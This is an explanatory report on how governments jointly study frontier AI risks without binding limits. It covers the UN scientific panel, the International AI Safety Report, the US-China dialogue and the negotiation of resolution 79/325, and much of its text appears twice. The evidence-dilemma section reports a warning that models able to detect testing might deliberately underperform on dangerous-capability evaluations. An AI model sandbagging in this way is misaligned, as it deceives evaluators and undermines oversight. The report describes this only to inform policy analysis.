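# International Arrangements for Studying Frontier AI Risks Before Agreeing Binding Limits

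## What joint study of frontier AI is and which arrangements exist

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These are large models, built mostly by private companies in the United States and China, that write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly work through long tasks without supervision. No treaty limits how anyone develops these systems, but since 2023 governments have set up arrangements to study their risks together. They appoint experts to review the research, jointly test models and collect reports from companies. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the subject.

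Joint study is any arrangement in which states gather or assess evidence together without accepting a binding limit. A binding limit is a duty under international law not to build, train or deploy certain AI systems, or to do so only under set conditions. For example, a treaty that banned training runs above a set amount of computing power unless inspectors had approved them would be a binding limit, but a joint declaration that companies ought to test their models before release would not, even if many heads of state signed it.

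Joint study and binding limits may turn out to be stages of one process, as people often describe them, but a government that backs a scientific panel has no obligation to act on its findings. If the panel reports that a class of systems is dangerous, the government can carry on as before without breaching anything it has signed. To agree on a limit, governments would have to settle questions that research can inform but not decide: where to set the limit, who checks compliance, what happens to a state that cheats, and who bears the losses from slower development.

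In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out, the text names no thresholds and creates no agency or testing regime, and neither the United States nor China was among the signatories at the launch. Governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds, the institution and any testing regime.

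### From Bletchley to Bridgetown

The British government hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and India signed its declaration, agreeing to work together on the risks of frontier models (Business Standard, *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*, 2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the summit that the gap between AI and its governance was "wide and growing" and asked for global oversight (*Sustained, Structured Conversation around Risks, Challenges, Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence Vital*).

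The 30 nations at Bletchley asked for a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning a report in which appointed experts weigh existing research for governments without doing new research. According to Cliffipedia's encyclopaedia entry *International AI Safety Report*, 96 experts contributed under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They issued an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, in time for the AI summit in Paris. A second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in Delhi.

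The United Nations took up the subject later, with a much wider membership. In September 2024 its member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy, and the United Nations traces its expert panel on AI to a commitment in that text. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Panel) and the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance (UN Dialogue), where the panel presents its findings. The UN Panel released its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), on 1 July 2026, five days before the first UN Dialogue opened in Geneva.

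On 25 September the United States and China announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for incident warnings. The US text calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese text calls it AI, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. On 23 November Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where he asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported. Neither the announcement nor the summit placed a new legal duty on any developer.

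### Four kinds of arrangement

States have used four methods so far, and they yield different sorts of evidence. An expert panel reviews published research and tells governments how far to trust it. Joint testing produces new results by having staff from several AI institutes (government bodies that test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute) run the same tests on the same model and compare their findings. A reporting scheme collects information that outsiders cannot generate, such as a company's account of its own safeguards or of an accident. In a bilateral dialogue, two governments exchange views, and perhaps warnings, mostly in private.

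| Kind | Main example | Founder | Members | Output | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | UN Panel | UN General Assembly, August 2025 | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | One summary report a year, plus thematic briefs | None |
| Expert panel | International AI Safety Report | 30 nations at the Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Independent experts under Yoshua Bengio, 96 for the first edition | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with an update between them | None |
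| Joint testing | International network of AI institutes | Governments at the Seoul AI summit, May 2024 | Nine states and the European Union at its launch in November 2024 | Joint test exercises and shared methods | None as a network |
| Reporting scheme | OECD framework for reporting on the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 and OECD, February 2025 | Companies that choose to report | Published answers to a common questionnaire | None |
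| Bilateral dialogue | US-China dialogue on AI | Presidents Trump and Xi, September 2026 | Two governments | Exchanges of views, and a planned channel for incident warnings | None |

The categories overlap. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent expects the US and China to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That would move the dialogue some way towards joint testing.

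The column on compulsion hardly varies. Nobody has to obey a finding or supply the evidence for it. The UN Panel noted that governments' experts primarily receive the test data that developers choose to share, although the law already requires some disclosure. A panel that cannot demand documents bases its assessment on what companies and academics have decided to publish.

The UN Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, but most of the systems they assess come from two, the United States and China. By the panel's figures, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China another 15%. A bilateral agreement could therefore cover most of the frontier, whereas even a comprehensive agreement among the other 191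 members of the United Nations could cover very little of it.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments that want to study AI risks before agreeing binding limits face what the UN Panel calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions well, the panel wrote, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make them".

Part of the lag comes from how fast the systems improve. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, a body that reports once a year would find that length three to eight times as great in each new report. Tests also become less useful as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best models answered 36% correctly in 2023 and now answer around 95%. Once every strong model gets nearly full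 marks, researchers can't use the test to tell which is stronger.

The rest of the lag has to do with who controls the tests and how far anyone can trust the results. Developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own models. Some models can apparently tell when they are being tested, and the panel warned that such a model might deliberately score low on a test for dangerous abilities, whether or not a human told it to. More testing of the same kind would then reveal little about what the model can do.

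Retellings of the dilemma tend to blur two problems. In UNRIC's *AI explained*, a plain-language summary from a UN information office, the problem is that findings may be out of date because the technology has moved on by the time enough data exist. Quicker studies would do much to fix that. The panel's own sentence describes a different problem, which is that the evidence may be good but come too late to use. Quicker studies help there only if governments are also willing to act on less than full proof.

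The idea is older than the UN Panel. The first International AI Safety Report, by Bengio's group, used the same phrase and gave equal weight to the opposite mistake. According to Cliffipedia, it warned that measures governments adopt before there is clear evidence of a risk could prove ineffective. This two-sided version is certainly more useful for negotiators, and I suspect for most readers, because opponents of early regulation can also accept a trade-off that leaves open which mistake does more harm.

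## What joint study of frontier AI is and which arrangements exist

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These are large models, built mostly by private companies in the United States and China, that write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly work through long tasks without supervision. No treaty limits how anyone develops these systems, but since 2023 governments have set up arrangements to study their risks together. They appoint experts to review the research, test models jointly and collect reports from companies. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the subject.

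Joint study is any arrangement in which states gather or assess evidence together without accepting a binding limit. A binding limit is a duty under international law not to build, train or deploy certain AI systems, or to do so only under set conditions. For example, a treaty might ban training runs above some amount of computing power unless inspectors had approved them. A joint declaration that companies ought to test their models before release is not a binding limit, even if heads of state sign it, because it creates no legal duty.

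A government that backs a scientific panel has no obligation to act on its findings. If the panel reports that a class of systems is dangerous, the government can carry on as before without breaching anything it has signed. People often describe joint study and binding limits as stages of one process, and they may turn out to be. To move from one to the other, governments would have to settle questions that research can inform but not decide: where to set the limit, who checks compliance, what happens to a state that cheats, and who bears the burden of slower development.

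The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement that the leaders of Finland and Norway launched in September 2026, gives some idea of how far governments are from agreeing binding limits. Its signatories want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out, neither the United States nor China was among the signatories at the launch, and the text names no thresholds and creates no agency or testing regime, so governments would still have to negotiate all of these.

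### From Bletchley to Bridgetown

The British government hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and India all signed the summit's declaration, agreeing to work together on the risks of frontier models, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the summit that the gap between AI and its governance was "wide and growing" (*Sustained, Structured Conversation around Risks, Challenges, Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence Vital*).

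The most lasting result of the Bletchley summit was a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, commissioned by the 30 nations present. Appointed experts assess existing research for governments and do no new research. According to Cliffipedia's entry on the resulting *International AI Safety Report*, 96 experts worked on it under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They issued an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, in time for the AI summit in Paris. A second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in Delhi.

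The United Nations took up the subject later, with a much wider membership. In September 2024 its member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. The UN traces its expert panel on AI to a commitment in that agreement. The General Assembly created the panel, called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Panel), on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The same resolution set up the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance (UN Dialogue), where the panel presents its findings. The UN Panel released its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), on 1 July 2026, five days before the first UN Dialogue opened in Geneva.

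On 25 September the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for incident warnings, and China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The US text uses the term "super intelligence" for the subject, while the Chinese text uses "AI". On 23 November Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, as Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported. None of these events placed a new legal duty on any developer.

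### Four kinds of arrangement

States have used four methods so far, and they yield different kinds of evidence. An expert panel reviews published research and tells governments how far they can rely on it. Joint testing produces new results. Staff from several AI institutes (government bodies that test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute) run the same tests on the same model and compare the results. A reporting scheme collects information that outsiders cannot generate, such as a company's account of its safeguards or of an accident. In a bilateral dialogue, two governments exchange views, and perhaps warnings, mostly in private.

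| Kind | Main example | Founder | Members | Output | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | UN Panel | UN General Assembly, August 2025 | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | One summary report a year, plus thematic briefs | None |
| Expert panel | International AI Safety Report | 30 nations at the Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Independent experts under Yoshua Bengio, 96 for the first edition | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with an update between them | None |
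| Joint testing | International network of AI institutes | Governments at the Seoul AI summit, May 2024 | Nine states and the European Union at its launch in November 2024 | Joint test exercises and shared methods | None as a network |
| Reporting scheme | OECD framework for reporting on the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 and OECD, February 2025 | Companies that choose to report | Published answers to a common questionnaire | None |
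| Bilateral dialogue | US-China dialogue on AI | Presidents Trump and Xi, September 2026 | Two governments | Exchanges of views, and a planned channel for incident warnings | None |

The categories overlap. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expects the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That would move the dialogue somewhat closer to joint testing.

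The column on compulsion hardly varies. Nobody has to obey a finding or supply the evidence for it, so the lack of compulsion affects a study before it reaches any conclusions. The UN Panel noted that government experts primarily receive the test data that developers choose to share, although the law already forces some disclosure. A panel that cannot demand documents has to base its assessment on what companies and academics have decided to publish.

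Geography makes this worse, because the UN Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries but most of the systems they assess come from the United States and China. By the panel's figures, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China another 15%. An agreement between these two governments could therefore cover most of the frontier, leaving very little for the other 191 UN members to cover by agreeing among themselves.

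### The evidence dilemma

Governments that want to study the risks before agreeing limits face what the UN Panel calls the evidence dilemma. The panel wrote that policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions well, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make them".

Part of the lag comes from how quickly AI improves. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow to between three and eight times its previous value between annual reports. Researchers also can't use a test to tell which strong model is better once they all get nearly full marks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best models answered 36% correctly in 2023 and around 95% by the time of the panel's report.

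The rest of the lag has to do with who controls the tests and how far the results can be trusted. Developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own models. Some models may also detect when they are being tested, and the panel warned that such a model might underperform on tests for dangerous abilities, whether or not a human had instructed it to. In that case, more tests of the same kind would add little knowledge of what the model can do.

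Retellings of the dilemma tend to confuse two problems. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a plain-language summary from a UN information office, warns that the technology may have changed by the time enough data exist, leaving the findings out of date. Quicker studies would largely fix this. The panel's own sentence is about good evidence arriving too late to be used. Quicker studies help with that problem only if governments are also willing to act on less than full proof.

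Bengio's group used the phrase before the UN Panel existed, in the first International AI Safety Report. According to Cliffipedia, that report also warned that measures governments adopt before there is clear evidence of a risk could prove ineffective. Negotiators will probably find this version more useful because it recognizes that governments can act too early as well as too late, so opponents of early regulation can accept it too. It doesn't settle which mistake is worse.

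The UN Panel's mandate prevents it from answering that question. Its work must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, which means it can inform governments' choices but not recommend one. Guterres is under no such restriction, and he told governments at the launch, "Do not wait", as UN News reported in *‘The science is here’*.

The panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and pointed to three remedies: harder tests in which models carry out real tasks, methods for inspecting what goes on inside a model, and monitoring after release. These are sensible, but inspecting a closed model requires access to its internals, which the developer controls, and monitoring after release relies partly on usage data, which the developer also holds. The panel's optimism therefore depends a good deal on developers' cooperation, which no arrangement in the table can require.

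### Framework conventions and the binding law that exists

Diplomats commonly use a framework convention to start cooperating before the evidence is settled. This is a treaty that sets up cooperation and study first and leaves specific limits to later agreements, called protocols. States that join one typically accept a general aim, regular meetings and some duty to report. Each protocol must be negotiated and ratified separately, so a state can belong to the convention without accepting that protocol's limits. The ozone treaties are the usual model. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals; those came in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

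The UN's arrangements for AI have not reached even the convention stage. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* explains that the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue rest on a General Assembly resolution, which no parliament had to ratify, and that the Assembly may decide on their future during a review at its 82nd session. Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the Bridgetown summit that the "framework" Guterres wants is neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

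The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a treaty called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, helped negotiate it. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, parties must keep AI systems from undermining democratic institutions and provide for transparency and oversight.

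The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including at least three that are members.

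Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), drawing on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, attributes the slow pace of ratification partly to procedural steps such as parliamentary votes and legal checks. It also points to weak incentives, since governments already enjoy the reputational benefit of having signed, while entry into force would create a conference of the parties to interpret the text and monitor how states apply it. Signing does have some legal effect, because the general law of treaties obliges signatories not to defeat a treaty's purpose before they ratify. But this flexible text has one ratification more than two years after it opened for signature, so agreement about the facts is unlikely to lead quickly to a limit on training.

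The convention would not be that limit even if it were in force. It covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national security and, with some exceptions, research and development on systems not yet in use, which is the stage when frontier models are trained. It also lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, which made 91% of notable models in 2025 by the UN Panel's count. China has not signed the convention, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

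The EU has declared that it will meet its duties regarding private companies mainly through its AI Act, a 2024 regulation. The act comes closer to a limit than any other existing law. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models to document them. It has also required providers of the most powerful models, which it presumes to pose a systemic risk if their training took more than 10^25 computing operations, to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Other parts of the act do not apply yet. In July 2026 the UN Panel described incident reports from providers of "high-risk" systems, those in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices, as still to come.

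But the act is the law of one regional union, and it reaches developers only because they want to sell there. It does not limit how capable a model may be. The European Commission can order a dangerous general-purpose model off the Union's market, but it cannot stop a company in California or Hangzhou from training one and keeping it in its own country.

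## What states demand before they accept a joint study

Governments negotiated for eight months over the UN Panel, which cannot bind anyone. The drafts, letters and votes from those negotiations are the best evidence of what states want before they accept joint study.

In the Global Digital Compact, states asked the president of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators, diplomats who run a negotiation and write its drafts. One had to come from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, a page by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The UN ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica took on the work. According to the United Nations' timeline *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025), consultations opened on 17 January 2025 and the first version, called the zero draft, followed on 19 March. Delegations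 went through that draft five times, and the co-facilitators issued four revisions (rev1 to rev4) between 15 May and 17 July. The Assembly adopted the final text on 26 August.

### The clauses of resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is four pages long, and much of it limits what the panel may do.

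The preamble confines the resolution, and all activities of the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue, to the non-military domain. This exclusion depends on what people use AI for, which is awkward because frontier models have both civilian and military uses. The panel can presumably assess whether a commercially available model could help someone break into a power company's network. Its remit excludes how an air force uses the same model to pick targets, and anything a defence ministry builds for itself.

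Within the civilian domain, the panel's task is to synthesise and analyse existing research. The resolution gives it no power to run tests, commission studies or demand a company's data. The co-facilitators initially planned a broader role. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which drew together the first consultations with states, proposed that the panel also scan the horizon, give early warnings about fast-moving technologies and start its own research on gaps in countries' capacity. The zero draft, as quoted in comments by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), still had the panel assess AI's "capabilities" and identify biases in models. By rev1, judging from the summary in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the co-facilitators had narrowed the task to existing research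 on opportunities, risks and impacts.

The panel can still warn governments about an urgent danger, provided that others have already done the research. It may issue thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary.

The annual report must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive. The June draft has the full phrase, while CADE's summary of the May draft mentions only a "policy-relevant" report. For governments, the non-prescriptive requirement is mainly protection against embarrassment, because if the panel cannot advise a ban, no government has to explain why it ignored the advice.

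The Secretary-General must support the panel "within existing resources and mandates", which in UN language means that the Secretariat gets no new funds for the job. States, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, provided these are public. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, noted that the UN was cutting its workforce at the time. They expected its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to play a central role, but the office had secured only a handful of posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding. They asked for clear rules on which donors the office may accept. That seems right, because the funding clause allows AI companies to help pay for an assessment of their own products. It also lets a government that dislikes the panel's work withhold contributions.

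The last clause lets the Assembly decide whether to continue the panel's terms during a review at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The current members' terms run until 11 February 2029, so the Assembly could rewrite or end the mandate while they are still serving. The clause does not end the panel automatically, and it leaves unclear what happens if the Assembly decides nothing.

### From the June draft to the final text

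Three of the United Nations' revisions survive in full: the *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* of 4 June (rev2) and the drafts of 24 June (rev3) and 17 July (rev4). The table compares them with the resolution.

| Subject | Rev2, 4 June | Rev3, 24 June | Rev4, 17 July | Final text, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | A passing reference to the Compact's non-military scope | Resolution does not touch military AI | Exclusion also covers the activities of the panel and dialogue | Same as rev4 |
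| Conflicts of interest | Candidates have encouragement, but no duty, to disclose | Candidates must disclose | Same as rev3 | Same as rev3 |
| Briefings to the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year, with the panel's co-chairs | Same as rev4 |
| Nominations by states | "Due consideration", together with other nominations | Same as rev2 | No mention | "Due consideration", with no mention of other nominations |
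| Limit on members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Voluntary funding | Allowed | Allowed if public | Same as rev3 | Same as rev3 |
| Next agreed text on AI governance | A chapter in the 2027 review | A separate resolution before the review | A declaration that governments negotiate | Consultations on "common understandings" |
| Future of the mandate | Assembly must review it | Assembly may decide whether it continues | Same as rev3 | Same as rev3 |

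The rules on members' independence got stricter during the negotiation, so the drafts don't quite show a steady weakening. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists the duty to disclose conflicts of interest, the ban on UN employees and the limit per nationality as additions in rev3. The number of briefings to the Assembly also increased.

States first strengthened and then weakened the plans for what should follow the study. In rev2, AI governance was to get a chapter in the 2027 review. In rev3, it became the subject of a separate Assembly resolution, which CADE reported was a contentious point in the talks. Three weeks later, the co-facilitators replaced the resolution with a declaration, which CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) identified as the main change in rev4. The phrase "intergovernmental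 negotiations" suggests that governments would still have negotiated the declaration line by line. The final text replaced the negotiations with consultations and the declaration with "common understandings on priority areas". None of the versions would have produced a binding limit, since General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, yet states still would not commit in advance to writing another one.

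It is mostly unclear who wanted each change. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the co-facilitators, told delegations in their letter of 4 June that they had worked from edits proposed by states and added "bridging proposals" of their own where states disagreed. They did not name any delegation. The exclusion of military AI grew firmer in two successive drafts, so someone presumably pressed for it, but neither the letters nor the drafts identify who.

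The evidence on nominations is better. On 17 July the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, put rev4 under a silence procedure, meaning that the draft would go forward unless a delegation objected by the deadline in their covering letter to ambassadors, one o'clock the next afternoon. They called rev4 the final draft, but a UN list of documents, copied in *AI governance cooperation* (2025), includes a rev5 of 1 August. Rev4 had removed the clause about nominations by states, and the final text restored it. The developing countries probably contributed to its return, since their statement on the day of adoption shows that they had repeatedly asked for a say in nominations. They had also asked for "a clear outcome for the dialogue", but the final text was weaker on that point than rev4. The two changes look like a trade, although the texts alone cannot prove one.

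### The dispute over a link to governments

The developing countries negotiated as the Group of 77 and China (G77), a UN bloc of 134 states. Tony Oweke represented the bloc in UN negotiations on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that the bloc argued for a link through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance, and for a larger role in nominating its members. He writes that the developed countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

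Oweke was on one side of this argument, but both sides' public statements broadly support his account. In the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), Iraq's delegation listed the bloc's priorities as capacity-building, participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the dialogue and continuity "under a strong intergovernmental framework". Denmark, speaking for the European Union, told the same meeting that the EU had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

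Rev1 contained the strongest version of a link between states and the panel. It would have created a "Plenary on AI", a body of states under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. A committee of 20 would have chosen the panel's members. The plenary would have elected ten of that committee from people nominated by states, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other ten. Under the *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), by contrast, the Secretary-General was to appoint a 20-member expert committee himself. The provisions in rev1 lasted less than three weeks. Rev2 contained neither the plenary nor the appointment committee, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* noted, and neither came back.

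The argument for a link is that governments are more likely to use findings they helped commission. Oweke cites the UN's expert bodies on climate change and biodiversity, where governments help define the questions and approve the summaries while scientists assess the evidence. A plenary would also have given developing countries a forum where they hold a large majority. Few of them have companies or institutes working at the frontier, so they take part in most other efforts to study these systems at others' invitation.

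However, a government with a say over the panel's work can use it to delay or soften a finding it dislikes. Speed was also a difficulty, because by Oweke's figures the climate body needs six to seven years for a cycle of assessments and the biodiversity body three, whereas the UN Panel must report every year. He also acknowledges that politics has made approval in the climate body harder. It probably also helped the developed countries that they had little to lose from independence, since their universities and companies supply a large share of the expertise any AI panel must draw on.

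The developed countries won most of this dispute. The G77 kept consideration of states' nominations, a co-chair from a developing country, geographic balance, and briefings at which states can give the panel their views but cannot instruct it. One such briefing took place in the panel's first months of work. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* dates it to 19 June 2026, twelve days before the panel released its report.

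Oweke wrote that states adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency" because they could not agree on a fuller set of principles, and that the panel therefore had to devise its own working methods. Britain and China made non-binding requests when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. Britain urged the members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. China asked them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

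Civil society groups got less of what they wanted. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human-rights organisation that followed the talks, complained in June that the draft had no clear connection to the UN's human-rights bodies. The final text lists human rights among the dialogue's subjects but makes no such connection. Mishra and Manger also found that the resolution gives civil society a limited role.

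### Consensus in August, a vote in February

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, according to the UN's record of the resolution. This means only that no state asked for a vote, and a government can let a text pass this way without supporting it.

The United States was willing to demand a vote at the same meeting, and did so on a resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It was the only country to vote against, and the result was 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. The UN's summary of the meeting mentions no American statement on the AI text.

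Less than six months later, on 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote when the Assembly was due to appoint the 40 panel members recommended by the Secretary-General. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the 193 members have no recorded vote. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

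The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the Assembly to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" advanced technologies. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also criticised the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members, two of whom are American.

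Ukraine supported the panel, and its objection was much narrower. It alleged that the expert Russia had nominated had a conflict of interest because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The UN's account gives no reason for Paraguay's or Tunisia's position. Both belong to the G77. Uruguay had just told the Assembly on the group's behalf that it regretted the vote, so not all members followed the bloc's common position.

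The United States has not explained in any of these statements why it stayed silent when the panel was created in August and then voted against its members, so any explanation is an inference. Part of its objection could only have arisen later, because in August there were no names or selection process to criticise, and in February the American delegation objected to the panel "as currently constituted". But its claim that AI is none of the UN's business applied equally to the August resolution.

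Washington seems more likely to have disliked the panel all along than to have changed its mind in the intervening months. In late September 2025, the State Department was already describing its aim in international bodies as AI governance that would "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", as NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported. Washington probably thought the August text was too weak to be worth opposing. By then the other states had given up the planned resolution and the declaration. A vote would not have stopped the panel in either month, since the Assembly needed only a majority.

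Lovelace warned about regulation even though the panel has no power to regulate and is not allowed to recommend regulations. Those limits did not reassure the United States, whose delegation treated the study as a first step towards regulation. This may be unfair to the panel, but it has some logic, because rev3 had referred to a future resolution on AI governance and many of the states that voted in favour hope for international rules. In its August statement, the G77 had asked for "comprehensive international frameworks".

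The United States still took part, at working level, in the UN process whose expert panel it had voted against. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that an adviser from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy spoke at the UN Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, stressing adoption and economic growth.

### The narrower mandate from Bletchley

The International AI Safety Report was easier to set up. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it after the Bletchley summit, according to the government's notice on the report's advisory panel, and did not have to negotiate with the General Assembly. An interim version appeared about six months after the summit, while the UN needed 21 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to the UN Panel's first report. Bengio now also co-chairs that panel, with the Filipino journalist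 Maria Ressa, so the choice of chair explains little of the difference in speed.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Systems it covers | General-purpose AI | All AI outside the military domain |
| Questions | Capabilities, risks and ways to reduce them | Opportunities, risks and impacts |
| Who set it up | Britain, after a summit of invited nations | All UN members |
| Who appoints the leadership | The British government commissioned the chair | Members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country |
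| Formal role of states | Nominees advise the chair | The Assembly appoints the members and hears briefings |

A government worried mainly about frontier AI would want a report on the risks of general-purpose AI. For many developing countries, such a report leaves out half the subject. The G77's August statement began with what AI could do for public services, education, health and the economy, and with the danger that the technological divide would widen. Its members would hardly have accepted a mandate limited to safety. The UN gained a much wider membership by adding opportunities and impacts, but its 40 experts now have to cover agriculture and education as well as cyberattacks in one annual report.

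Britain let the 30 nations invited to Bletchley, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), each nominate someone to an advisory panel. These representatives advise Bengio on the report's content and promote its findings at home, according to the British government's list of the panel's members. They do not vote on the text, so a government can have a nominee on the panel without endorsing anything in the report.

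For this reason the list is poor evidence of which governments backed the second edition, from February 2026. Britain last updated the list seven months earlier, on 4 July 2025, when Australia had yet to nominate anyone. It shows only which governments Britain had invited to advise. Neither the list nor American participation at Bletchley in 2023, under a different president, establishes whether the United States supported the finished report.

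### Four conditions, and the exceptions to them

States most consistently demand that a joint study take away very little of their sovereignty. Neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report can compel anyone to act, yet the American delegation opened its objection in February with the words "With sovereignty in mind". Evidently, even a small loss of sovereignty is too much for a government that expects to lose more later. EU members have accepted a much larger loss. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models. But these states had already given wide powers to common institutions before AI became an issue, and few other countries have done anything similar.

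States also kept military AI out of the UN Panel's work, and tightened the exclusion as the talks went on. But since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty to which the United States, China and Russia all belong. The delegates are officials who answer to their governments, and the group works by consensus, so any of these governments can block a conclusion. States apparently accept discussing military AI among themselves, but they have refused to let independent experts examine their armed forces' use of it.

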